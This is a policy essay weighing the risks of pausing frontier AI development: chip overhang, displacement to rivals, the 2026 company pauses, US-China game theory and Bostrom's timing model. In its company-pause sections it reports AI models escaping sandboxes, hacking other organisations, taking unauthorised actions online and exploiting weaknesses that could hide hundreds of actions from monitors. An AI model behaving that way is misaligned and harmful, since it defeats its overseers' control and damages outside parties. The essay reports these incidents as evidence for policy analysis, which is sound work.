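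The chips that pile up during a pause can also run finished models. A reader of Stein-Perlman's analysis guessed that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips to train but only about eight to run. By that ratio, the chips that trained a model could run 1,250 copies of it, and 25 times as many chips could run more than 31,000. If the model could do AI research, its developer could have all those copies doing research from the first day.

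*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes instead that the danger of advancing depends on how far the frontier moves, not on how fast, so a jump adds no danger of its own. Overhang makes things worse only if moving the same distance faster is more dangerous. It probably is, because faster progress leaves less time for testing, but nobody has measured how much more dangerous it is.

### The argument that a pause would backfire

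Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in a 2023 debate that a pause would increase the risk of catastrophe. She said alignment research advances by trial and error, so researchers need new models to find and correct mistakes. A pause then would have restricted them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. Governments would probably not restrict chip research, because many other products need chips.

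PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* quotes Belrose's estimate that AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty, if the performance that a dollar buys keeps doubling every two and a half years. If governments lifted the pause suddenly, developers could use all of that improvement at once. Lifting it gradually would help, but she argued that the hardware legally available for training would still improve faster than it would have without a pause.

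Matthew Barnett, another researcher in the debate, argued that the jump grows with the length of the pause, and that governments that foresee this might keep extending the pause because they are afraid to end it. He gave the example of Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy, which the government intended to last three months but which became part of a plan to close every reactor. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

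A pause that governments never lift causes no jump, so the danger of a permanent pause and the danger of a jump partly exclude each other. The worst case is a long pause that ends suddenly, perhaps because a court strikes it down or a rival country announces a breakthrough.

### What a two-year pause would postpone

Suppose the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold each year. A two-year pause would then defer up to 25-fold growth, and the size of the jump when the pause ends would depend on how much of that growth could happen immediately.

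| What happens during the pause | Largest possible run when it ends |
|---|---|
| Chip production, chip design and spending continue at the old pace | 25 times today's |
| Investors lose interest, so available compute only doubles each year | 4 times |
| Chips improve at Belrose's rate, but nobody spends more on them | 1.7 times |
| Chip production, chip design and spending all stop | The same as today's |

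Most of the growth over two years comes from developers buying more chips, and little comes from better chips. Ending chip production alone wouldn't be enough either. A run with 25 times as many chips as Astra's would need about 2.5 million, or an eighth of the world's frontier AI chips, and a rich enough developer might assemble that many from existing stock.

Even with the 25-fold jump, the stockpile would only return developers to the old trend, although a rush of new money at the end of a pause might take them past it. Judging by the time OpenAI probably spent on Astra, a developer that started a 25-fold run on the day the pause ended might need about six months to train the model, and would finish about six months later than it would have without a pause. The harm would come mainly from covering two years of growth in six months. If everything had stopped during the pause, the same model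 would arrive two years late, after growth at the usual speed.

More compute may also speed up progress less than those figures suggest. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, so 25 times the compute would make it five times as fast. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause that both a leader and a follower obey while compute keeps growing. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after 24 months of compliance, so it would progress roughly twice as fast. Nobody has been able to test the central assumptions of either model.

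### Would progress really catch up?

Stein-Perlman argues that overhang matters only if the limit ends suddenly or fails to bind developers, and only if progress can return to roughly where it would have been without the limit. A stable limit that nobody can evade continues to constrain developers, however many chips they own. But a limit might end suddenly if it had an expiry date, a court found it illegal, or a government became alarmed by a rival's progress.

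On the second condition, Stein-Perlman thinks AI progress would partly catch up after a pause, but he doesn't know how much. Developers learn by doing, so a training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the same team had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. A pause removes that practice, along with some of the revenue, data, recruits and research tools that each new generation of models brings.

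Construction could slow the recovery as well. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that the largest data centres take between about two years to build, for a site in Abilene, Texas, and four or five, for Meta's Hyperion. A major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. If building stopped during a pause, developers couldn't make up the lost growth in a few months, but the buildings would be ready if companies had kept building to serve more customers.

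*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, also from AI Impacts, looks for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 as the war diverted industry, but engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very rapid gains followed, though they didn't quite reach the old trend. People rarely expect a full recovery. Advocates of nuclear power, for example, hope that lighter regulation would cut construction costs tenfold, whereas extending the 1960s trend to the present would predict a millionfold cut.

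The search suggests several reasons why jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, American scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later. Investors and students also move to other fields, and a ban reduces demand for whatever the technology needs, which for AI means chips. A reader on AI Impacts made the serious objection that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI progress may be limited mainly by compute, which would keep getting cheaper. Demand for chips may also fall less than the search suggests, because companies would still need them to run existing models. The search found hardly any bans that ended completely, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if one did.

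### Do developers with less compute find better methods?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best evidence on algorithmic overhang. Peter Barnett, who works at MIRI, catalogued 36 methods used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each one. About half could have been developed with eight H100 chips, and about half with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. A quarter needed almost no operations, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same arithmetic. Many better methods could therefore still accumulate under a limit on compute alone.

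That may become less true, because among the methods that did need substantial computing, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, the typical such method in 2028 will need about 10²⁴ operations, the threshold for the draft treaty's ban on training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists two related findings from 2025 as reasons AI progress might not accelerate: better methods may require larger training runs, and extra research effort may require more compute for experiments. If so, a strict pause would delay many discoveries as well as their use.

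Peter Barnett's data come from a period when leading companies had plenty of compute, so they don't show how researchers behave when it is scarce. He thinks strict limits could push researchers towards methods that need less compute. DeepSeek, which has had to work around American restrictions on chip exports, developed five of the 17 methods he catalogued for its model. But he cautions that companies tend to cite their own work, so that share is probably too high. Stein-Perlman doubts that developers can easily substitute ideas for compute. He asks why a company that could find much better methods by moving staff to the problem hasn't already done so. Methods would probably keep improving during a pause on training, but there is no good evidence that a shortage of compute would make them improve faster.

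### Stopping the chips as well

In response to Belrose, PauseAI says it also supports pausing relevant improvements in hardware and methods, though it concedes that limits on methods would be harder to enforce. It also wants any pause to last until people know how to build safe AI. But a halt to improvements would still let factories keep making today's chips, a gap that the hardwired pause would close. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute* argues for getting rid of advanced AI chips altogether.

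Governments might be able to stop chip production quickly, because the machines that print the most advanced chips have remote kill switches, according to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*. The controls on chips and research in MIRI's draft treaty address both kinds of overhang, but monitoring production doesn't by itself keep the stock of chips from growing. Matthew Barnett doubts that a ban on chips would work for long. The price of computation has halved every two or three years, so even a ban that made chips about ten times as expensive might lose its effect within a decade.

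Another approach is to let chips accumulate but control how quickly developers can use them. Stein-Perlman suggests a ceiling on training compute that rises gradually. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, a 2026 post, proposes stretching the amount of progress made in 2025 over five to ten years, which would avoid choosing an end date. But a slowdown creates overhang too. If the rules let the largest training run grow 1.5-fold a year while developers could manage fivefold, then after two years developers could train with 11 times the legal limit, and a sudden repeal would let them do so at once.

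Spare chips could even improve safety, provided a rule stops developers from using them to catch up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a developer that normally spends half its compute on making models more capable, while its total compute quadruples each year. If it starts a year late, it can keep to its original pace with only an eighth of its compute and put most of the rest into safety research.

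### Less useful than it looks, or worse than no pause?

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a post written in 2023, objects that people often conflate these two claims. An example with made-up numbers shows how much more the second claim requires. Suppose AI would reach a dangerous level in 24 months without a pause. Researchers gain two units of useful safety knowledge a month while models are improving, but only one during a pause, because they have only the old models to study.

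| Policy | Months from restart to the dangerous level | Safety knowledge by then |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 24 | 48 |
| Two-year pause, no catch-up | 24 | 24 + 48 = 72 |
| Two-year pause, some catch-up | 18 | 24 + 36 = 60 |
| Two-year pause, faster catch-up | 12 | 24 + 24 = 48 |
| Two-year pause, very fast catch-up | 6 | 24 + 12 = 36 |

For overhang to make a pause less useful than it looks, there only has to be some catch-up. With 18 months of progress after the restart, the pause adds 12 units of knowledge, half of what someone who ignored overhang would expect. Only the last row makes the pause worse than none. In general, that happens when

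b × (C − c) > a × P

where *P* is the length of the pause in months, *a* is the knowledge gained in each of them, *b* is the knowledge gained in each month of progress, and *C* and *c* are the months needed to reach the dangerous level without and with overhang.

Belrose's case depends largely on a low *a*. She pointed out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had no capable models to study and mostly produced theory, which she thought had achieved little. If a month of pause were worth only a quarter of a unit, even the 18-month row would fall to 42 units, below the 48 without a pause. But during a pause now, safety researchers could study Astra and its rivals, so their work should be worth more than it was in 2020 or would have been during the GPT-4 pause Belrose had in mind.

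*Against “argument from overhang risk”* focuses on *c*. A pause would reduce investment in chips, research, infrastructure and recruitment, and some of the work in each has to happen in sequence. If the last stretch before superintelligence would take only a couple of years anyway, safety researchers would not lose much time unless developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most. The post considers such rapid catch-up unlikely, but it would be more plausible if chip production and data-centre construction had continued throughout the pause.

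A longer pause can allow a bigger jump, as Matthew Barnett says, but in this calculation overhang can take away at most the whole 24 months of progress, worth 48 units. A pause of more than four years would therefore be a net gain even if the jump were instantaneous, assuming each month of pause is as productive as the last. Barnett expects the returns to fall as a pause goes on, and if they fell far enough, the extra years would never make up for the jump.

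## Would a pause hand the lead to less careful developers?

A pause can pass the lead to developers it doesn't cover, who may be less careful. In September 2026, President Trump cited the race with China when he rejected a slowdown. He told reporters that the United States was leading and that he wanted to "keep it that way", according to Hendrix.

The harm from displacement depends on how far the pausing developer is ahead of the next one, and whether the next one is less careful. Suppose the leading company's next system would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe, and the runner-up, three months behind, would build a version with a 12% chance. If the leader stops for good, the dangerous system arrives three months later and the risk rises by two percentage points. If the runner-up is just as careful as the leader, the system still arrives three months later, but the risk stays at 10%.

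### When one company pauses

A company with a three-month lead can pause for six weeks and still be in front, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". This kind of pause can't last longer than the lead itself without letting rivals pass. If the company pauses for a year, its rivals will probably pass it, which he calls "dropping out of the race". It can then stop for as long as it likes, but its rivals will go on creating the risk it wanted to avoid.

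Carlsmith notes that it could still reduce that risk by providing safety research that everyone can use. If such research cut the runner-up's risk from 12% to 9% in the example above, the world would be safer than if the leader had carried on.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful company does more good when it leads. Anthropic asks its recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in those practices. He admits that a company in second place can also have this influence, though less of it, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to improve their safety. He also considers Anthropic's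 own standards badly inadequate. If he is right, the world would lose little if Anthropic gave up the lead.

### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work twice in 2026. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated testing environment. Two weeks later, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described a similar pause at Anthropic. Both pauses involved reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

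The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers the September pause, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) covers the pause that began in November. The table also uses the companies' posts, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

| Pause | What prompted it | What stopped | For how long |
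|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | AI agents escaped a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face | Some reinforcement learning; the largest planned training run | Two weeks; the large run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Claude models took unauthorised actions online during tests | Riskier reinforcement learning; outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days |
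| Anthropic, November | No incident; the company wanted a higher standard of safety | The first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

Some work continued during each of these pauses. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research went on during the November delay and will make up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after its largest training run could go ahead.

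Rivals kept releasing models during OpenAI's 11-day pause. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. On an index of model capability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra shared first place in early September with a score of 53, but Opus 5.5 led with 58 by the end of the month.

That looks like displacement, but the pause can't have caused much of it. Opus 5.5 came out two days after OpenAI stopped, so Anthropic must have trained it earlier. OpenAI probably lost more ground by shelving its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The company says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), but a figure would be more useful.

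Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day its six-week delay was announced, ABC News reports. Other news may have moved the price, but shareholders evidently didn't expect the company to lose its position because of the delay.

#### What recurred afterwards

OpenAI's August pause did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, about three weeks after the large training run could restart, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, the company fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October.

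Later that month METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, described further weaknesses from a review of OpenAI earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not checked the repairs. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident on 9 September, but it may have happened before the company's summer pause.

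The pauses gave the companies time to make real repairs, but anyone who thought the August pause had ended the danger would have been wrong within weeks.

#### Were the rivals less careful?

If OpenAI or Anthropic had fallen behind, Google or Meta might have moved ahead. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that models from all four companies broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs and announced them itself. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, and Google disclosed this in September after questions from the Wall Street Journal.

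These accounts suggest that the companies differ in how open they are. They don't show which companies are safer, because a developer that looks harder for incidents will find more of them. But all four had the same basic failure, so a change of leader among them might not change the risk by much.

All four pauses were also too short to properly test whether less careful developers would take the lead, and no leading company has yet stopped for a year. American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, by Amodei's estimate, so a delay of 11 days or six weeks mostly uses up a company's existing lead.

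### Anthropic's changed promise

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Under the new version of the policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

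The new version puts the displacement argument into company policy. Anthropic may still give up a lead by slowing down, but it no longer promises to drop out of the race. The argument is reasonable for a company that believes its rivals are less careful. But if every company adopted the same rule, nobody would have to pause in a close race, which is when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

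Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic paused some work in the summer, although it had earlier said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails. In November, Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors.

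Amodei's remedy is a law that binds every company. OpenAI wants shared standards for a similar reason, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). The company says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable rules, and that common standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

### When one country pauses

A national law could stop all of a country's developers at once, so none of them would fall behind a domestic competitor. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about such laws, since governments already make airlines and drug companies prove that their products are safe. But a law that stopped only American developers could give China the lead.

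Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He isn't neutral, because he wants both a slower pace and tighter controls on chip exports, and the size of the gap matters to both arguments. Benchmark scores also show a gap, though they can't be converted directly into months. The Chinese company Xiaomi says its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scores 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. That was about seven points behind the leaders of early September and about 12 behind Opus 5.5.

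Xiaomi's model is also open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify it. In the comparison Xiaomi cites, the next two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, are also Chinese and score 45 and 44. An American pause would leave all three available, and no government can recall a model that people have already copied.

#### How long before China took the lead?

Suppose American developers are nine months ahead of Chinese developers and stop for two years. If the Chinese developers advance as fast as the Americans had been, they catch up after nine months and end the pause 15 months ahead. If they advance at half that speed, they catch up after 18 months and end the pause three months ahead. At a third of that speed, they are still a month behind when the pause ends.

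Chinese developers' speed depends partly on the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the government would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that America has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Chinese developers may also slow down if American companies stop producing new models for them to learn from. But American researchers idled by a pause could take their knowledge abroad.

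Americans are split over whether falling behind would be acceptable, so an American pause might end at the first sign of a Chinese lead.

#### Less careful, or less welcome?

People may fear a Chinese lead because a Chinese developer might be more likely to lose control of a superintelligence, or because it might keep control and China's government might use the system to dominate the world. When Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", he seems to be worried mainly about domination.

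Carlsmith takes that fear seriously. He thinks AI safety advocates have often been too quick to dismiss it, perhaps because they consider extinction far worse than permanent dictatorship or doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence. He thinks neither reason justifies ignoring it.

There is less evidence that Chinese developers would be more careless. The incidents in KTVU's list all involve American companies, so we can't use them to compare American and Chinese developers. Xi Jinping told Trump in November that AI should remain under human control, but leaders can say that without changing how anyone trains a model. An American pause could therefore make the worst political outcome more likely without making an accident more likely, and people who support or oppose a pause should say which of these two risks they are counting.

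### Two countries deciding whether to race

Carlsmith's example of a race between two countries includes both dangers. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country wins, 60% if the rival wins and 10% if neither rushes. If humanity survives, the winner of a race leads the world, while the two countries share it if neither rushes.

Carlsmith doesn't put numbers on how much your country values each outcome, so suppose that survival in a world it leads is worth 1, survival in a shared world 0.75, survival in a world the rival leads 0.5, and extinction zero. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning. The expected value of racing against a racing rival is then

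0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.35

If your country holds back while the rival races, the rival wins and the value is only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The table gives all four results.

| Your country's choice | If the rival races | If the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Hold back | 0.20 | 0.68 |

Your country does better by matching its rival, whether the rival races or holds back. If it raced while the rival held back, the risk of extinction would rise from 10% to 50%, and your country doesn't value the chance to lead the world enough to accept that increase. With these values, it should hold back if it thinks the rival is more than about 46% likely to hold back too.

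#### Why this is not a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two suspects each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both stayed silent. If AI development worked like that, your country would race even if its rival were certain to hold back.

Carlsmith compares his example to a stag hunt instead. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both wait for it, but either can catch a hare alone. Each hunter should therefore do whatever they expect the other to do. Someone who insists that China will never hold back can help bring about the race they predict, because a rival that expects America to race has good reason to race too.

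The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if your country places a low enough value on a rival-led world. If that world is worth no more than extinction and a shared world is worth 0.5, holding back beside a restrained rival is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, less than the 0.50 from racing. If a shared world is always worth the midpoint between a world your country leads and one its rival leads, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does once a rival-led world is worth less than about 0.11. Someone who thinks permanent dictatorship would be nearly as bad as extinction can therefore consistently want to race against a restrained rival. They should still prefer an enforceable joint pause to a race between both countries, since with these values the pause is worth 0.45 and the race 0.25.

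Carlsmith also describes a case in which holding back is always better. Suppose both countries in a race finish a superintelligence, either system can cause extinction, and the two failures are independent. The chance of survival is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Even if survivors have an equal chance of living under either country, racing when the rival also races is worth 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, while holding back is worth 0.20.

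False beliefs could matter more than any of these values. A government that sees no risk of extinction will race whatever its rival does, and may not want a joint pause either. Trump's public remarks leave out that risk. If they reflect his government's view, it won't hold back, even with inspections and treaties, until it takes the danger seriously.

### When the main powers pause together

If the United States and China both paused, the lead could pass only to countries much further behind, or to people in either country who broke the rules. Countries outside the agreement would also need chips from a supply chain that its members could largely control. A joint pause should therefore shift much less AI development to others than a pause by the United States alone, as long as both governments comply.

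The lead could shrink even if nobody cheated. Before a developer could resume, somebody would have to judge whether its next system was safe. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's secret methods without revealing them to competitors. Carlsmith doubts this would work between rival powers. If the United States had to show its methods to an international body with Chinese staff, it would assume China would soon have them. A secret project could then use them too.

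The countries could share all their methods openly, but the leader would have to give up much of its advantage. They could also ban development with no procedure for approving more of it, which would keep the secrets safe but leave the pause with no planned way to end. Carlsmith mentions more neutral inspectors and AI tools for checking safety claims as possible compromises, though he isn't sure either would be enough.

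#### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 the US and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before Trump travelled to Shenzhen to meet Xi, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that the countries planned a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

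Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Rediff reports that they agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. None of these aims would limit training, so the talks are still a long way from a joint pause. But shared tests and warnings could give each government some evidence that the other takes the danger seriously. In the two-country example, a country's belief about this can determine whether holding back makes sense.

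#### Offering to stop if the other side stops

Displacement would probably be largest if the most careful developer stopped alone for several years while a less careful rival close behind could still buy chips and copy the leader's methods. It would be smallest if all the leading developers stopped together, everyone else was years behind, and inspectors could confirm that the work had stopped.

Most campaigners want a pause of the second kind, or at least a conditional one, in which a company or country promises to stop only if its rivals do. In the two-country example, a country that makes this offer gets 0.68 if the rival accepts and complies. If the rival refuses, both countries race and it gets 0.35, the same as without the offer. A country that stops alone risks getting 0.20. So the warning that China would race ahead, which Scott Alexander's fictional opponent keeps repeating, is a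 strong objection to stopping alone but not to making a conditional offer.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) deals with displacement in a similar way in its plan to slow development. Each company would first admit independent evaluators, who could confirm that it was keeping its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Some of the coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government help. Amodei believes the plan could give safety work an extra year or two without the United States losing its lead.

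A conditional pause needs inspections that would catch a cheating country before it got far ahead. If the other side refuses to pause, both countries keep racing and still face all the risks that involves.

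## How much risk would an imperfect pause remove?

Secret development, a jump in progress afterwards and a shift to less careful developers would each make a pause less protective than it looks. A simple formula puts them together:

Risk with a pause = *h* × (risk if it holds) + (1 − *h*) × (risk if it fails)

Here *h* is the chance that developers everywhere keep to the pause until its planned end. Every risk is for the same period, such as this century. The figures in the two examples below are illustrative.

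Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% without a pause, 8% with a pause that holds and 25% with one that fails. A failed pause raises the risk in this example because it may leave a careless developer in the lead or a large stock of unused chips. If *h*, the chance that the pause holds, is 60%, the risk with a pause is 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 25% = 14.8%.

The pause removes 5.2 percentage points of risk, but a person who assumes that it eliminates the danger thinks it removes 20. That person overlooks the 8 points that remain even if the pause holds, the 4.8 points lost to the chance that it doesn't hold, and the 2 points added by the extra harm a failed pause does. Carla, who judges a pause as if it will hold, would think it removes 12 points.

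With these figures, the pause does more harm than good if *h* is below about 29%. The table's second column repeats the calculation for someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely.

| | Moderate risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without a pause | 20% | 90% |
| Risk if the pause holds | 8% | 30% |
| Risk if the pause fails | 25% | 92% |
| Risk with a pause, if *h* is 60% | 14.8% | 54.8% |
| Points the pause removes | 5.2 | 35.2 |
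| Points credited by someone who assumes elimination | 20 | 90 |
| The pause helps if *h* is above about | 29% | 3% |

In both columns, a person who assumes elimination greatly overvalues the pause but is still right to prefer it to doing nothing. The mistake changes the decision only if the pause has serious drawbacks or competes with another policy. In the moderate case, a licensing system that removed eight points of risk with the same drawbacks would be better than the pause, but this person would reject it. They would also accept a pause with drawbacks as bad as ten points of risk, which is more than the pause is worth. A critic who shows that supporters overvalue a pause therefore still has to show that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits or that an alternative is better.

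Two people can also disagree about a pause without either being biased. If both put *h* at 20%, the one with the moderate figures should oppose the pause, because it would raise the risk to 21.6%. The one with the high figures should support it, because it would cut the risk from 90% to 79.6%.

### Estimates of the risk with and without a pause

Many AI researchers have published a probability of catastrophe, but few have said how much a pause would change it. Greenblatt (2025) comes close in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. He estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, in which countries coordinate ten years of slow development, and at 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anybody makes a dedicated effort to reduce the risk.

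The 68-point gap can't be attributed to a pause alone, because the plans also differ in how much safety work developers do and how much support they get from institutions. A world willing to carry out Plan A would probably take many other precautions too. The correct baseline for the formula is the risk in that same world if it tried something other than a pause, which is presumably well below 75%. The figures are also one researcher's judgements, and there are no past AI takeovers to check them against.

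Greenblatt thinks Plan A would work very well, but he concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which depend more on the staff and leaders of AI companies. He weighs how likely each plan is as well as how much risk it leaves, whereas Carla would have chosen Plan A based on the 7%.

Carlsmith's figures for a race between two countries are hypothetical, so they don't provide another estimate. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes, without depending on a particular figure, that delay tends to lower the total risk to humanity if AI is dangerous compared with the other threats, and to raise it if AI is comparatively safe. The paper adds that, during the delay, war or accumulated hardware could make AI riskier, while improvements in human intelligence could make it less risky.

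So the 8% in the moderate example depends on when the pause ends. A longer pause gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but it also increases the chance of harm from other dangers in the meantime.

### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

Some critics compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, but Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares it to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will do so before long. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, about 170,000 of whom die every day, and asks how long they should wait for a safer operation.

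He begins with a choice between building superintelligence immediately and never building it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left to live. With a safe one, medicine could keep everybody's yearly chance of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would mean a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it lengthens the average life when

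(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the assumption that safe superintelligence would extend the average remaining life to 1,400 years. If it extended it only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure is easy to misread as advice to go ahead at almost any risk. It applies only if the alternative is never to build superintelligence, and Bostrom spends most of the paper on the more realistic option of building it later. Each year of delay lets safety research reduce the AI risk by some fraction, while people go on dying of ordinary causes at a rate of 2.5% a year, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life. His formula says they should stop waiting when the AI risk has fallen to

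(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the much lower rate afterwards, and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the AI risk. The table gives results from this formula.

| AI risk today | Wait if research cuts it by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 4 years |
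| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| AI risk at which waiting should end | 69% | 19% | 3% |

These cuts are fractions of the remaining risk, so a 10% cut lowers a 20% risk to 18%. The longest waits occur when research speed is moderate, because very slow research makes waiting pointless unless the starting risk is very high, and very fast research soon reduces the risk enough that no more waiting is needed.

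Bostrom adds that people should wait longer if they care less about the distant future, or if they value their next ten years more than ten years in a later century. They should wait less if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. By his account, an effective treatment for ageing would make waiting much less risky. If people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, they could allow 50 years for safety research at about the same risk of death as a ten-year delay carries now.

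Safety research may not progress at a steady rate, and this complication matters more for a pause than any other. Bostrom expects the fastest progress in the weeks and months after developers have a system that is ready to become superintelligent but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then test the actual system and use it in their work. When the model includes this faster progress, the best pause usually starts at this late stage and lasts for months or a few years. Under some assumptions, developers should hurry to reach that stage.

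On that view, most pauses that campaigners want would start too early. But the late pause requires someone to stop when they have the most valuable machine ever built and rivals may be weeks behind. Bostrom accepts that nobody controls the timing as precisely as in his model. He doesn't claim that the model supports any particular policy, and he lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. For instance, an exemption for national security could move AI work into secret military programmes, and a pause that came too early could make people unwilling to try another.

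### What the calculation leaves out

The most common objection is that Bostrom ignores everyone who hasn't been born. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, and Carlsmith calls leaving them out "a morally glaring omission".

Bostrom says plainly that he is examining one moral perspective and leaving the others for later work. Haggstrom, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, argues in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing which perspective to publish first, since politicians and AI executives may treat the results as advice.

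Haggstrom also doubts that the model describes what people alive today want. He guesses that if you asked someone what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, they would sooner dismiss the question than agree to even 1%. He offers no survey to support this, but Carlsmith makes a similar point from people's behaviour. If Bostrom were right about their interests, they ought to be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, and they plainly aren't. They may not have thought about it, or may not believe that such long lives will ever be possible. But many also care about their grandchildren and about humanity continuing, which a calculation of their own life expectancy leaves out.

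Haggstrom's remaining complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He concedes that requiring everyone to agree would be too much, since that would amount to a ban.

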